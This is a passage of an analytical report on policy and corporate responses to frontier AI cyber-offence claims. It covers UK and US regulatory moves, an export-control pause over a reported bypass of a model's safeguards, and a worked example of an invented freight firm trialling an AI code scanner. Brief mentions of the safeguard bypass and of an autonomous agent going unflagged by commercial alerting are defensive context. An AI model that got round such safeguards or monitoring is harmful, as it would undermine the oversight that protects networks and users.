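The briefing came out in the same week as the AI Security Institute's first test of Mythos Preview, so it probably drew mostly on Anthropic's account, earlier AI tools and the writers' own experience. It said that abilities which once required a state's resources were becoming "broadly accessible", while the institute was more careful about what its results meant for real networks. The briefing's claim was premature for the strongest model, which Anthropic had restricted, and many of the AI-assisted attacks of the autumn relied on weak passwords. Its advice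 to rework incident plans was still sound, since a company needs a good plan for ordinary attackers too.

UK financial authorities took five weeks to act. In April the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos (Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026)). At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on weaknesses the model had found in the system's defences (CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026)). This gave regulators direct access to Anthropic's evidence, but not an independent assessment of it.

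In a joint statement on 15 May, the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, asked firms to take active steps to protect their systems and to detect, contain and respond to attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the statement adds no requirements but indicates how supervisors expect firms to apply the existing ones.

The authorities overstated the evidence when they wrote that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, even though they could by then draw on the institute's published tests. Models were faster and cheaper at some tasks, but in the institute's simulated attacks, Mythos Preview had often failed even against a network with no defenders. The exaggeration did little harm because the statement asked firms to do things they should have been doing already. It would have mattered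 much more if the authorities had used it to justify a measure such as banning banks from using the models.

### The US executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June, a week before Fable's release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

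The order set up ways for the government to gather its own evidence, so it didn't depend on any one test of Mythos. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order includes a framework for voluntary reviews of the most advanced models before release. It also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order also provides for classified benchmarks of AI models, so outsiders may never see some of the scores.

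Under the order, the government asks developers to share new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Fable came out seven days after the order was signed, so it couldn't have had a full review under the new system. Fox Business' sources said officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the order's first test case. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

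Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable and Mythos under older export laws. The executive order had ruled out any new mandatory licensing of AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to government. The licence requirement had a different legal basis, but a developer who had read the order would hardly have expected it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

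Anthropic says it worked closely with officials as they developed the order's approach, so one of the companies subject to the reviews helped to shape them. That isn't improper, since few people outside the AI companies understood the models well. The clearinghouse opened by mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. Moussouris questioned whether it would fix the gaps in the existing process. It could spare maintainers some duplicate reports, but they would still have to write the patches.

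### The December advice

After two OpenAI models took over the simulated Zero Energy network, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take these steps, which Infosecurity Magazine lists:

- Take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, and put the rest behind login systems or a corporate VPN.
- Know which systems are connected and who owns them.
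- Find and fix flaws in those systems within hours, not days.
- Monitor continuously and respond quickly to suspicious activity.
- Be able to isolate and restore systems while essential services keep running.
- Take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly.
- Use passkeys, protect administrator accounts, test backups and practise for incidents.

Haigh gave this advice alongside his warning against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into hardened organisations. He acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new.

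Most of the list would be good advice even if the test had been badly flawed. The exception is the deadline of hours, which is expensive to meet and depends on how fast attackers move. Estimates of that speed differ enormously. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, cites an average of 20 hours from disclosure to confirmed exploitation in April 2026, while VulnCheck's median for the first half of the year was 80 days. The two figures come from different sets of flaws, and an average and a median can differ widely even on the same set, so neither is a suitable deadline for every system. A deadline of hours makes sense for a flaw that an attacker can reach from the internet.

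For some organisations, that would be a drastic change. IAPS also cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment, in which only 15% applied patches at least once a month. A hospital or water company may be unable to switch off an old system without stopping the service it supports.

### What separated proportionate responses from hasty ones

The potential downside of overreacting explains the difference better than speed alone, since the Cloud Security Alliance's briefing came out very quickly.

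| Response | Outside tests at the time | Cost if the danger was overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Industry briefing, April | The first institute results came out the same week | Some budget and staff time |
| UK joint statement, 15 May | The institute's results were public | Small, because it added no rules |
| US executive order, 2 June | The institute's results were public | Small for developers, because the reviews are voluntary |
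| Export-control order, 12 June | No published test of the bypass | Every customer lost both models for at least two weeks |
| UK advice, December | The institute's Zero Energy results | Mostly work that also helps against ordinary attackers |

There is a good case for acting before the evidence is complete, because a government can restore access to a model but can't undo an attack. IAPS argued in the spring that policymakers should treat Mythos as an urgent national security risk, though it acknowledged that most evaluations relied on the developers' own reporting. It estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner, so a government that spent six months verifying the claims could have lost the whole head start. Most of IAPS's proposals, such as paying for open-source repairs and collecting better statistics on attacks, would be useful even if Anthropic had exaggerated.

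That argument also partly applies to Fable. Anthropic had said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. When someone reported a way past those safeguards, officials had reason to worry, and the company assuring them that the bypass was minor was also selling the product.

As an invented example, suppose officials thought there was a 10% chance that the bypass gave attackers a serious new ability. If it did, each day of access would do 20 units of harm. Each day of shutdown would do 1 unit of harm to defenders and customers. Leaving the model on would do 2 units of expected harm a day, so a pause would be justified. If a quick test lowered the chance to 2%, the expected harm would fall to 0.4 units a day, and officials should restore access.

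By that reasoning, a short pause on 12 June could have been justified. Anthropic had already compared Fable with other public models, and government testers could have repeated that comparison over a weekend, adding some harder flaws. Officials could have limited the pause to Fable and left Mythos 5 with the defenders using it. Anthropic could also have offered to block the disputed behaviour temporarily, as it eventually did, while it argued that the behaviour was harmless.

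Lutnick's order instead applied "until further notice" and gave Anthropic no standard to meet. When he partly relaxed it two weeks later, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

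## How should a security leader turn a report into decisions?

Like the officials who dealt with Fable 5, a company that reads a red-team report may have to act before anyone has checked the evidence. It can prepare by deciding early which evidence would change its mind.

Tarnbrook Freight, an invented company, has 600 staff, including 40 developers and two security engineers. Customers book lorries through a website the company built itself. In early December 2026, a supplier offers Tarnbrook an AI tool that scans code for flaws, and cites the 94.2% true positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard. The board has read that an AI model took over a company network in five hours.

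### One page for each claim

Tarnbrook's CISO starts by writing the supplier's claim as one sentence: "By November 2026, security firms had checked 6,376 flaws that Claude models reported in open-source software, and judged 94.2% of them real." Nothing in that sentence is about whether the flaws were serious, new or exploitable. The CISO then fills in the rest of the page:

| Entry | What Tarnbrook writes |
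|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Capability, specifically vulnerability discovery; no evidence about exploits, safeguards or attackers |
| Model version | Several Claude models combined |
| Budget | Unknown |
| Baseline | No older model or rival tool on the same code |
| Denominator | 6,376 reviewed findings out of 37,966 candidates, with serious-looking ones first |
| Who checked, and what they stood to gain | Six firms that Anthropic hired. Curl's maintainers, who had nothing to sell, found a real problem in 91% of a later batch but a vulnerability in only 11% |
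| Decision | Whether to buy a scanner for the booking site |
| What would change it | A trial on Tarnbrook's own code |

The gaps give the CISO a list of questions, though they don't make the claim false. The page also shows that the decision depends on a different claim, namely that the tool would find most of the serious flaws in Tarnbrook's code without taking too much of its engineers' time. Results from other people's software can't show whether that claim is true.

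The CISO therefore sets a standard before seeing any results. The tool must find at least half of the flaws Tarnbrook already knows about, and require no more than four hours of checking per real flaw. A CISO who chose these numbers afterwards would be tempted to pick ones the tool had already met.

### Which actions depend on the claim?

Some defences are worth having even if the tool turns out to be useless. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) summarises the annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which covers 337 incidents. Most successful attacks still used familiar weaknesses, and the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks had not made any new class of attack possible.

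The CISO makes rough estimates for five actions, using invented figures in thousands of pounds a year. If the claim is true, attackers with a similar tool could find the same flaws, so each defence would prevent more damage.

| Action | Cost | Loss avoided if the claim holds | Loss avoided if it doesn't | Expected net benefit at 50% | Worth doing if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
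| Take administrators' login pages off the internet | 20 | 120 | 60 | +70 | Any |
| Patch internet-facing systems within two days | 60 | 200 | 80 | +80 | Any |
| Rehearse recovery from backups | 30 | 100 | 70 | +55 | Any |
| Buy the scanner | 90 | 160 | 10 | −5 | 53% |
| Move three developers to a flaw-fixing team | 240 | 340 | 40 | −50 | 67% |

At a 50% chance, the scanner's expected benefit is half of 160 plus half of 10, or 85, which is 5 less than its cost of 90. It breaks even when 10 + 150*p* = 90, where *p* is the chance, so *p* is about 53%.

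The first three actions are worth taking either way. Faster patching has the smallest margin. If it prevented only half as much damage as the CISO expects, the claim would need at least a one-in-three chance of being true to justify the cost. That is a reason to limit the two-day deadline to systems that attackers can reach directly. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* describes similar official advice to start with technology at the edge of the network and work inwards. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC also advises companies with an internet-facing system they can't patch or monitor to assume, until they replace it, that intruders may already be inside.

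Large organisations can patch much faster. The UK's AI minister said in October that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government bodies take to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He was praising his own government's work, but even a much smaller improvement would help a company like Tarnbrook.

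A security team still can't treat every new flaw as urgent. The Next Web reports that published CVEs rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while known exploited flaws rose 10%. Exploitation seems to have sped up since then, so the team should watch for evidence of attacks on the products it uses.

### When waiting costs more than acting

Suppose an independent check of the claim would take three months. No result could change the first three decisions, so waiting for the check would cost Tarnbrook a quarter of those decisions' yearly benefit, about £51,000.

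Waiting makes more sense for the scanner. If Tarnbrook buys it now, it expects to lose £5,000 over the year. If it waits for a conclusive check, it has a 50% chance of nine months' use with a net benefit of £52,500, and otherwise it buys nothing, so its expected gain is about £26,000. A quick trial would be better still, because Tarnbrook would lose less of the year to waiting.

In an emergency there may be no time to verify anything. Suppose details of a serious flaw in the booking site's software leak one evening before a patch is ready. Closing the site overnight would cost £8,000 and a break-in would cost £600,000, so Tarnbrook should close the site if the chance of a break-in that night is above about 1.3%. If the alarm is false, staff can reopen the site in the morning.

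Reorganising a team is much harder to undo. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for finding the lowest-risk defensive tasks to automate, often those where the AI advises a person rather than changing a system directly. Tarnbrook could start with these tasks before it moves any staff. The NCSC also warned against simply waiting for AI defences to arrive, which is another reason to take the first three actions now.

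### The NCSC's ten questions

On 11 May 2026 the NCSC published "10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities". Its central warning, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, was that finding flaws could make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them. Four days later, the NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026) advised organisations to walk before they run.

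The ten questions also show how few flaws are exploited as zero-days. More than 40,000 flaws received CVEs in 2025. Of these, the guidance counts about 400 newly exploited ones on CISA's list, and about 40 that were zero-days when attackers first used them. Most organisations should therefore worry first about patching known flaws. But these figures are a poor guide to Tarnbrook's booking site, because flaws in code that only one company uses rarely get a CVE. If attackers broke in through such a flaw, it probably wouldn't appear among the 400 or the 40.

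These are the guidance's main concerns, with Tarnbrook's answers:

| Concern | Tarnbrook's answer |
|---|---|
| What do we want to achieve, and is AI the best way? | Find flaws in our own code; patches for bought software come first |
| Can we prioritise and fix what it finds? | We can fix about ten flaws a week, so we stop scanning if the queue exceeds a month's work |
| Where should we start? | With code that outsiders can reach |
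| Could information leak, and how long does the supplier keep it? | The supplier stores code for 30 days, so we remove passwords and keys first |
| What can the model access? | A copy of the code in a sandbox, with no route to live systems |
| Which countries' laws apply? | Our lawyer checks the supplier's server locations against customer contracts |
| Who verifies the results? | A second model, then an engineer |
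| Do we have the people? | Two security engineers and a developer who knows the code |
| Do we know how everything we use gets patched? | Not yet; the developer is listing every outside component |

New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI* (2026), adds that the tool should run under its own account with only the permissions it needs. It also recommends fixing root causes and whole classes of flaws, not just individual ones. If the scanner finds the same mistake on twelve pages, Tarnbrook should replace the shared code that allows it.

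A scanner that acts by itself needs an off switch too. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately. If the agent contacts other organisations' systems, those organisations should be able to tell easily whose it is.

### What the UK government found in its own code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which nine government organisations scanned their public code with frontier models. The scans produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding.

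A company can't budget from that £32, because it leaves out the cost of the staff who ran and checked the scans. Some of the flaws were already known and had other controls in place to contain them. One critical flaw the centre describes in detail could have let an outsider run code on a machine supporting a key government digital service by posting a specially written comment on a public project page. The outsider could perhaps also have stolen the access keys stored on that machine.

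Each team built its own system. One ran each code repository through a six-stage chain of AI agents, with each stage challenging the one before, and a person then checked every line. Another ran ordinary scanners first and had models investigate the leads. The centre concluded that a well-structured process mattered more than the choice of advanced model. It says this agrees with AISI's research, which found that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well if the process around them is good. Tarnbrook therefore needn't wait for access to a restricted model.

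By December the government had counted 1,352 flaws in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, from two pilots, according to parliamentary papers cited in Moise (2026), *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie*. That is about two and a half flaws per repository. The total probably includes the 407 from the hackathons.

Accounts differ on how many of these flaws the departments have fixed. Moise says the pilots helped to fix all 1,352, while WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had described over a thousand "potential" flaws in October. A government spokesperson quoted in CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* said only that departments had fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that attackers had used any. The spokesperson's version is the safest to repeat, because departments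 in the first trial concentrated on the critical and high-risk flaws they judged exploitable. The government is spending another £24 million to expand the work.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller trial that the AI Security Institute ran on a copy of its own cloud research platform. Staff spent two weeks comparing three methods, assuming that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

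The easiest method to start was to give a coding agent the source code and ask for a security review. It produced the most "high" and "critical" reports but also took the most human time. Many of the reported flaws were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit, and only the most experienced engineers could pick out the important ones.

The other two methods took longer to set up and gave more useful results. In one, an agent attacked the platform by itself, and in the other, a security researcher approved each of the model's actions. Both found a five-step route that an ordinary user could take to reach other people's data. One model found the route for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

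The trial also tested AISI's alerting. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one caught some of it. A company can collect the same kind of evidence at almost no extra cost by checking what its monitoring recorded during a scan.

None of these trials could measure what share of the flaws the models found, because nobody knew the total. The 1,352 flaws they found could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. To measure that share, a company needs code whose flaws it already knows.

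### Running a local trial

Tarnbrook has such code. In this invented example, its engineers and hired testers found 40 flaws in the booking site over three years, and the company fixed them all without publishing them. The CISO restores the code from before the fixes and removes the change history, repair tickets and comments, because the tool could find the answers there.

Published flaws would inflate the tool's score, because they could be in its training data or it could look them up during the trial. Suppose 20 of the 40 flaws were public, and the tool found all of those because they were in its training data, but only 10 of the other 20. It would score 75%, although it finds only 50% of unpublished flaws. The 50% matters to Tarnbrook, because nobody has published the flaws still in its code. To prevent lookups, the CISO also blocks all internet access except the connection to the model.

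The trial then has five steps:

1. The CISO fixes the model version, the number of tokens and the number of runs, and gives a cheaper model the same code and the same number of tokens as a baseline.
2. The engineers agree that a finding is real only if an attacker could use it. An ordinary bug counts as wrong, however well the report describes it.
3. They tell both models to give evidence that a person can check, such as a working demonstration. Cisco got better results this way than by telling models to be more careful, according to Axios.
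4. They judge each report without knowing which model wrote it, and record how long that takes.
5. Only then do they compare the reports with the list of 40 flaws.

The tool files 50 reports, of which 30 match known flaws, 5 describe real flaws that nobody had noticed, and 15 are wrong. The engineers spend two hours on each report.

- Precision, the share of reports that are right, is (30 + 5)/50, or 70%.
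- Recall, the share of known flaws that the tool found, is 30/40, or 75%.
- Triage takes 50 × 2 = 100 hours for 35 real flaws, or about 2.9 hours per real flaw.

The new flaws count towards precision but not recall, because recall covers only the known set. They also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws the code contained. If the tool was equally good at finding known and unknown flaws, the total was about 35/0.75, or 47. Tarnbrook now knows of 45, which would leave about two undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, since flaws that people overlook may also be hard for the tool to find.

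With so few reports, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at about 56% to 81% for precision and 60% to 86% for recall. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the tool would find more than half of the known flaws, and triage would take about 3.6 hours for each real one, so it meets the CISO's standard. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the intervals show, because one mistaken assumption can cause several wrong reports.

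The baseline shows what the company would get for less money. Tarnbrook pays £1,000 for the tool's tokens, £100 for the cheaper model's and £60 for an hour of an engineer's time:

| | New tool | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 90 |
| Known flaws found | 30 | 24 |
| New real flaws | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong reports | 15 | 64 |
| Precision | 70% | 29% |
| Recall | 75% | 60% |
| Triage per real flaw | 2.9 hours | 6.9 hours |
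| Tokens and triage per real flaw | £200 | £419 |

The cheaper model costs twice as much per real flaw because engineers spend so long on its false reports. If the model had filtered those out itself, it might have cost less per real flaw than the other model, so Tarnbrook should try a second automated check before ruling it out.

The CISO initially put the chance that the claim would hold for Tarnbrook at 50%. Suppose a good tool would pass this trial 90% of the time and a poor one 20%. After a pass, the chance rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. The scanner's expected net benefit is now about £43,000 a year, so Tarnbrook should buy it.

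The new team also passes its 67% threshold, but the trial didn't measure how quickly developers fix what the tool finds. Tarnbrook therefore lends one developer to the security engineers for three months before it decides on a permanent team. The CISO also reserves ten flaws from another product for the next trial and keeps them secret, because the supplier has now seen the first 40.

### Questions for the vendor

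A trial can't settle everything, and some of the answers belong in the contract:

- Which model version will we get, and will you warn us before you change it?
- Which safeguards apply to our account, and will we know if a query goes to a weaker model?
- What did an older model and a cheap rival find in the same code on the same budget?
- How many findings did the software's owners accept as new vulnerabilities, leaving out duplicates and ordinary bugs?
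- How many searches found nothing, and what did they cost?
- Who checked your results, who paid them, and could they have published a bad one?
- Where do you store our code and the flaws you find in it, for how long, and can you train on either?
- What would we use if you had to withdraw the model overnight, as Anthropic did in June?
- What is the tool bad at?

If the vendor can answer the last question by naming a programming language or type of flaw the tool handles badly, it has probably tested the tool properly, and Tarnbrook can check the answer in its own trial.

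### Wording for a board

The headline that Tarnbrook's board read was about a simulated network, and it gave the time of the fastest run. The CISO's paper for the January meeting separates what the models did from the company's own exposure and from what nobody knows yet:

> In a UK government test published on 1 December 2026, two AI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run. The faster model typically needed about 15 hours. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Eleven of our systems face the internet, and three of them lack current patches. Nobody responds to our alerts between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. or at weekends. We don't know whether such a model could get into our network from outside, or whether our alarms would catch it. The test didn't establish either, and we will test our alarms in February. We ask for £110,000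 to reduce our internet exposure, patch faster and rehearse recovery. We recommend this spending even if the test poorly reflects real attacks. We also ask for £90,000 for a code scanner that passed a trial on our own software.

The capability paragraph is dated because a stronger model may soon make it obsolete. The exposure paragraph uses only Tarnbrook's own records, so directors can ask for the same numbers next quarter and see whether they have improved. No paragraph gives a probability that AI will break into the company, because nobody has the evidence to calculate one.

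Directors should ask questions in return. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, suggests several, including how the company would cope with more frequent patching and what it learned from its last incident exercise. Tarnbrook has never held one, and its board would learn more about the company's readiness from that answer than from any model's test score.

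### When to review the decisions

| Date or event | What Tarnbrook reviews |
|---|---|
| Now | Any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, which the NCSC considers probably out of date |
| 1 January 2027 | Patching deadlines, because Anthropic's shorter disclosure targets start to apply to new reports |
| 3 March 2027 | Whether attackers can download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 June 2027 | The capability paragraph, which will be six months old |
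| The supplier changes the model | The scanner's results on the ten flaws held back |
| AISI repeats its test with the router fixed, or someone tests the models against live defenders | The uncertainty paragraph |
| A freight company reports an attack that used a new exploit | Patching deadlines and the rule for closing the booking site |

The March date comes from an AISI estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the strongest ones. The NCSC cited that estimate in its December advice, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so an open-weight equivalent could appear between January and March 2027. The NCSC says only that one is likely during 2027. If none has appeared by March, the CISO should keep the item on the list with a new date.

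### Organisations without testers

A twelve-person accountancy firm that writes no software has no code to scan and needn't read system cards. Most of its security flaws are in products it buys. In this situation, New Zealand advises asking suppliers how they find and fix flaws, and installing their security updates as quickly as possible. For the firm, that mostly means turning on automatic updates and replacing any product that no longer gets them.

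It can also take remote-login pages off the internet, use passkeys and spend an afternoon checking that it can restore its files from a backup. If another company runs its IT, the owner should ask how soon that company installs critical updates and who answers an alert at night.

Small firms have reason to do this soon. According to techUK, the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI defences, and those with old technology and little money to become more attractive targets. A £2.4 million UK government fund gives small and medium-sized businesses 75% off a new Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections such as prompt updates and access controls.
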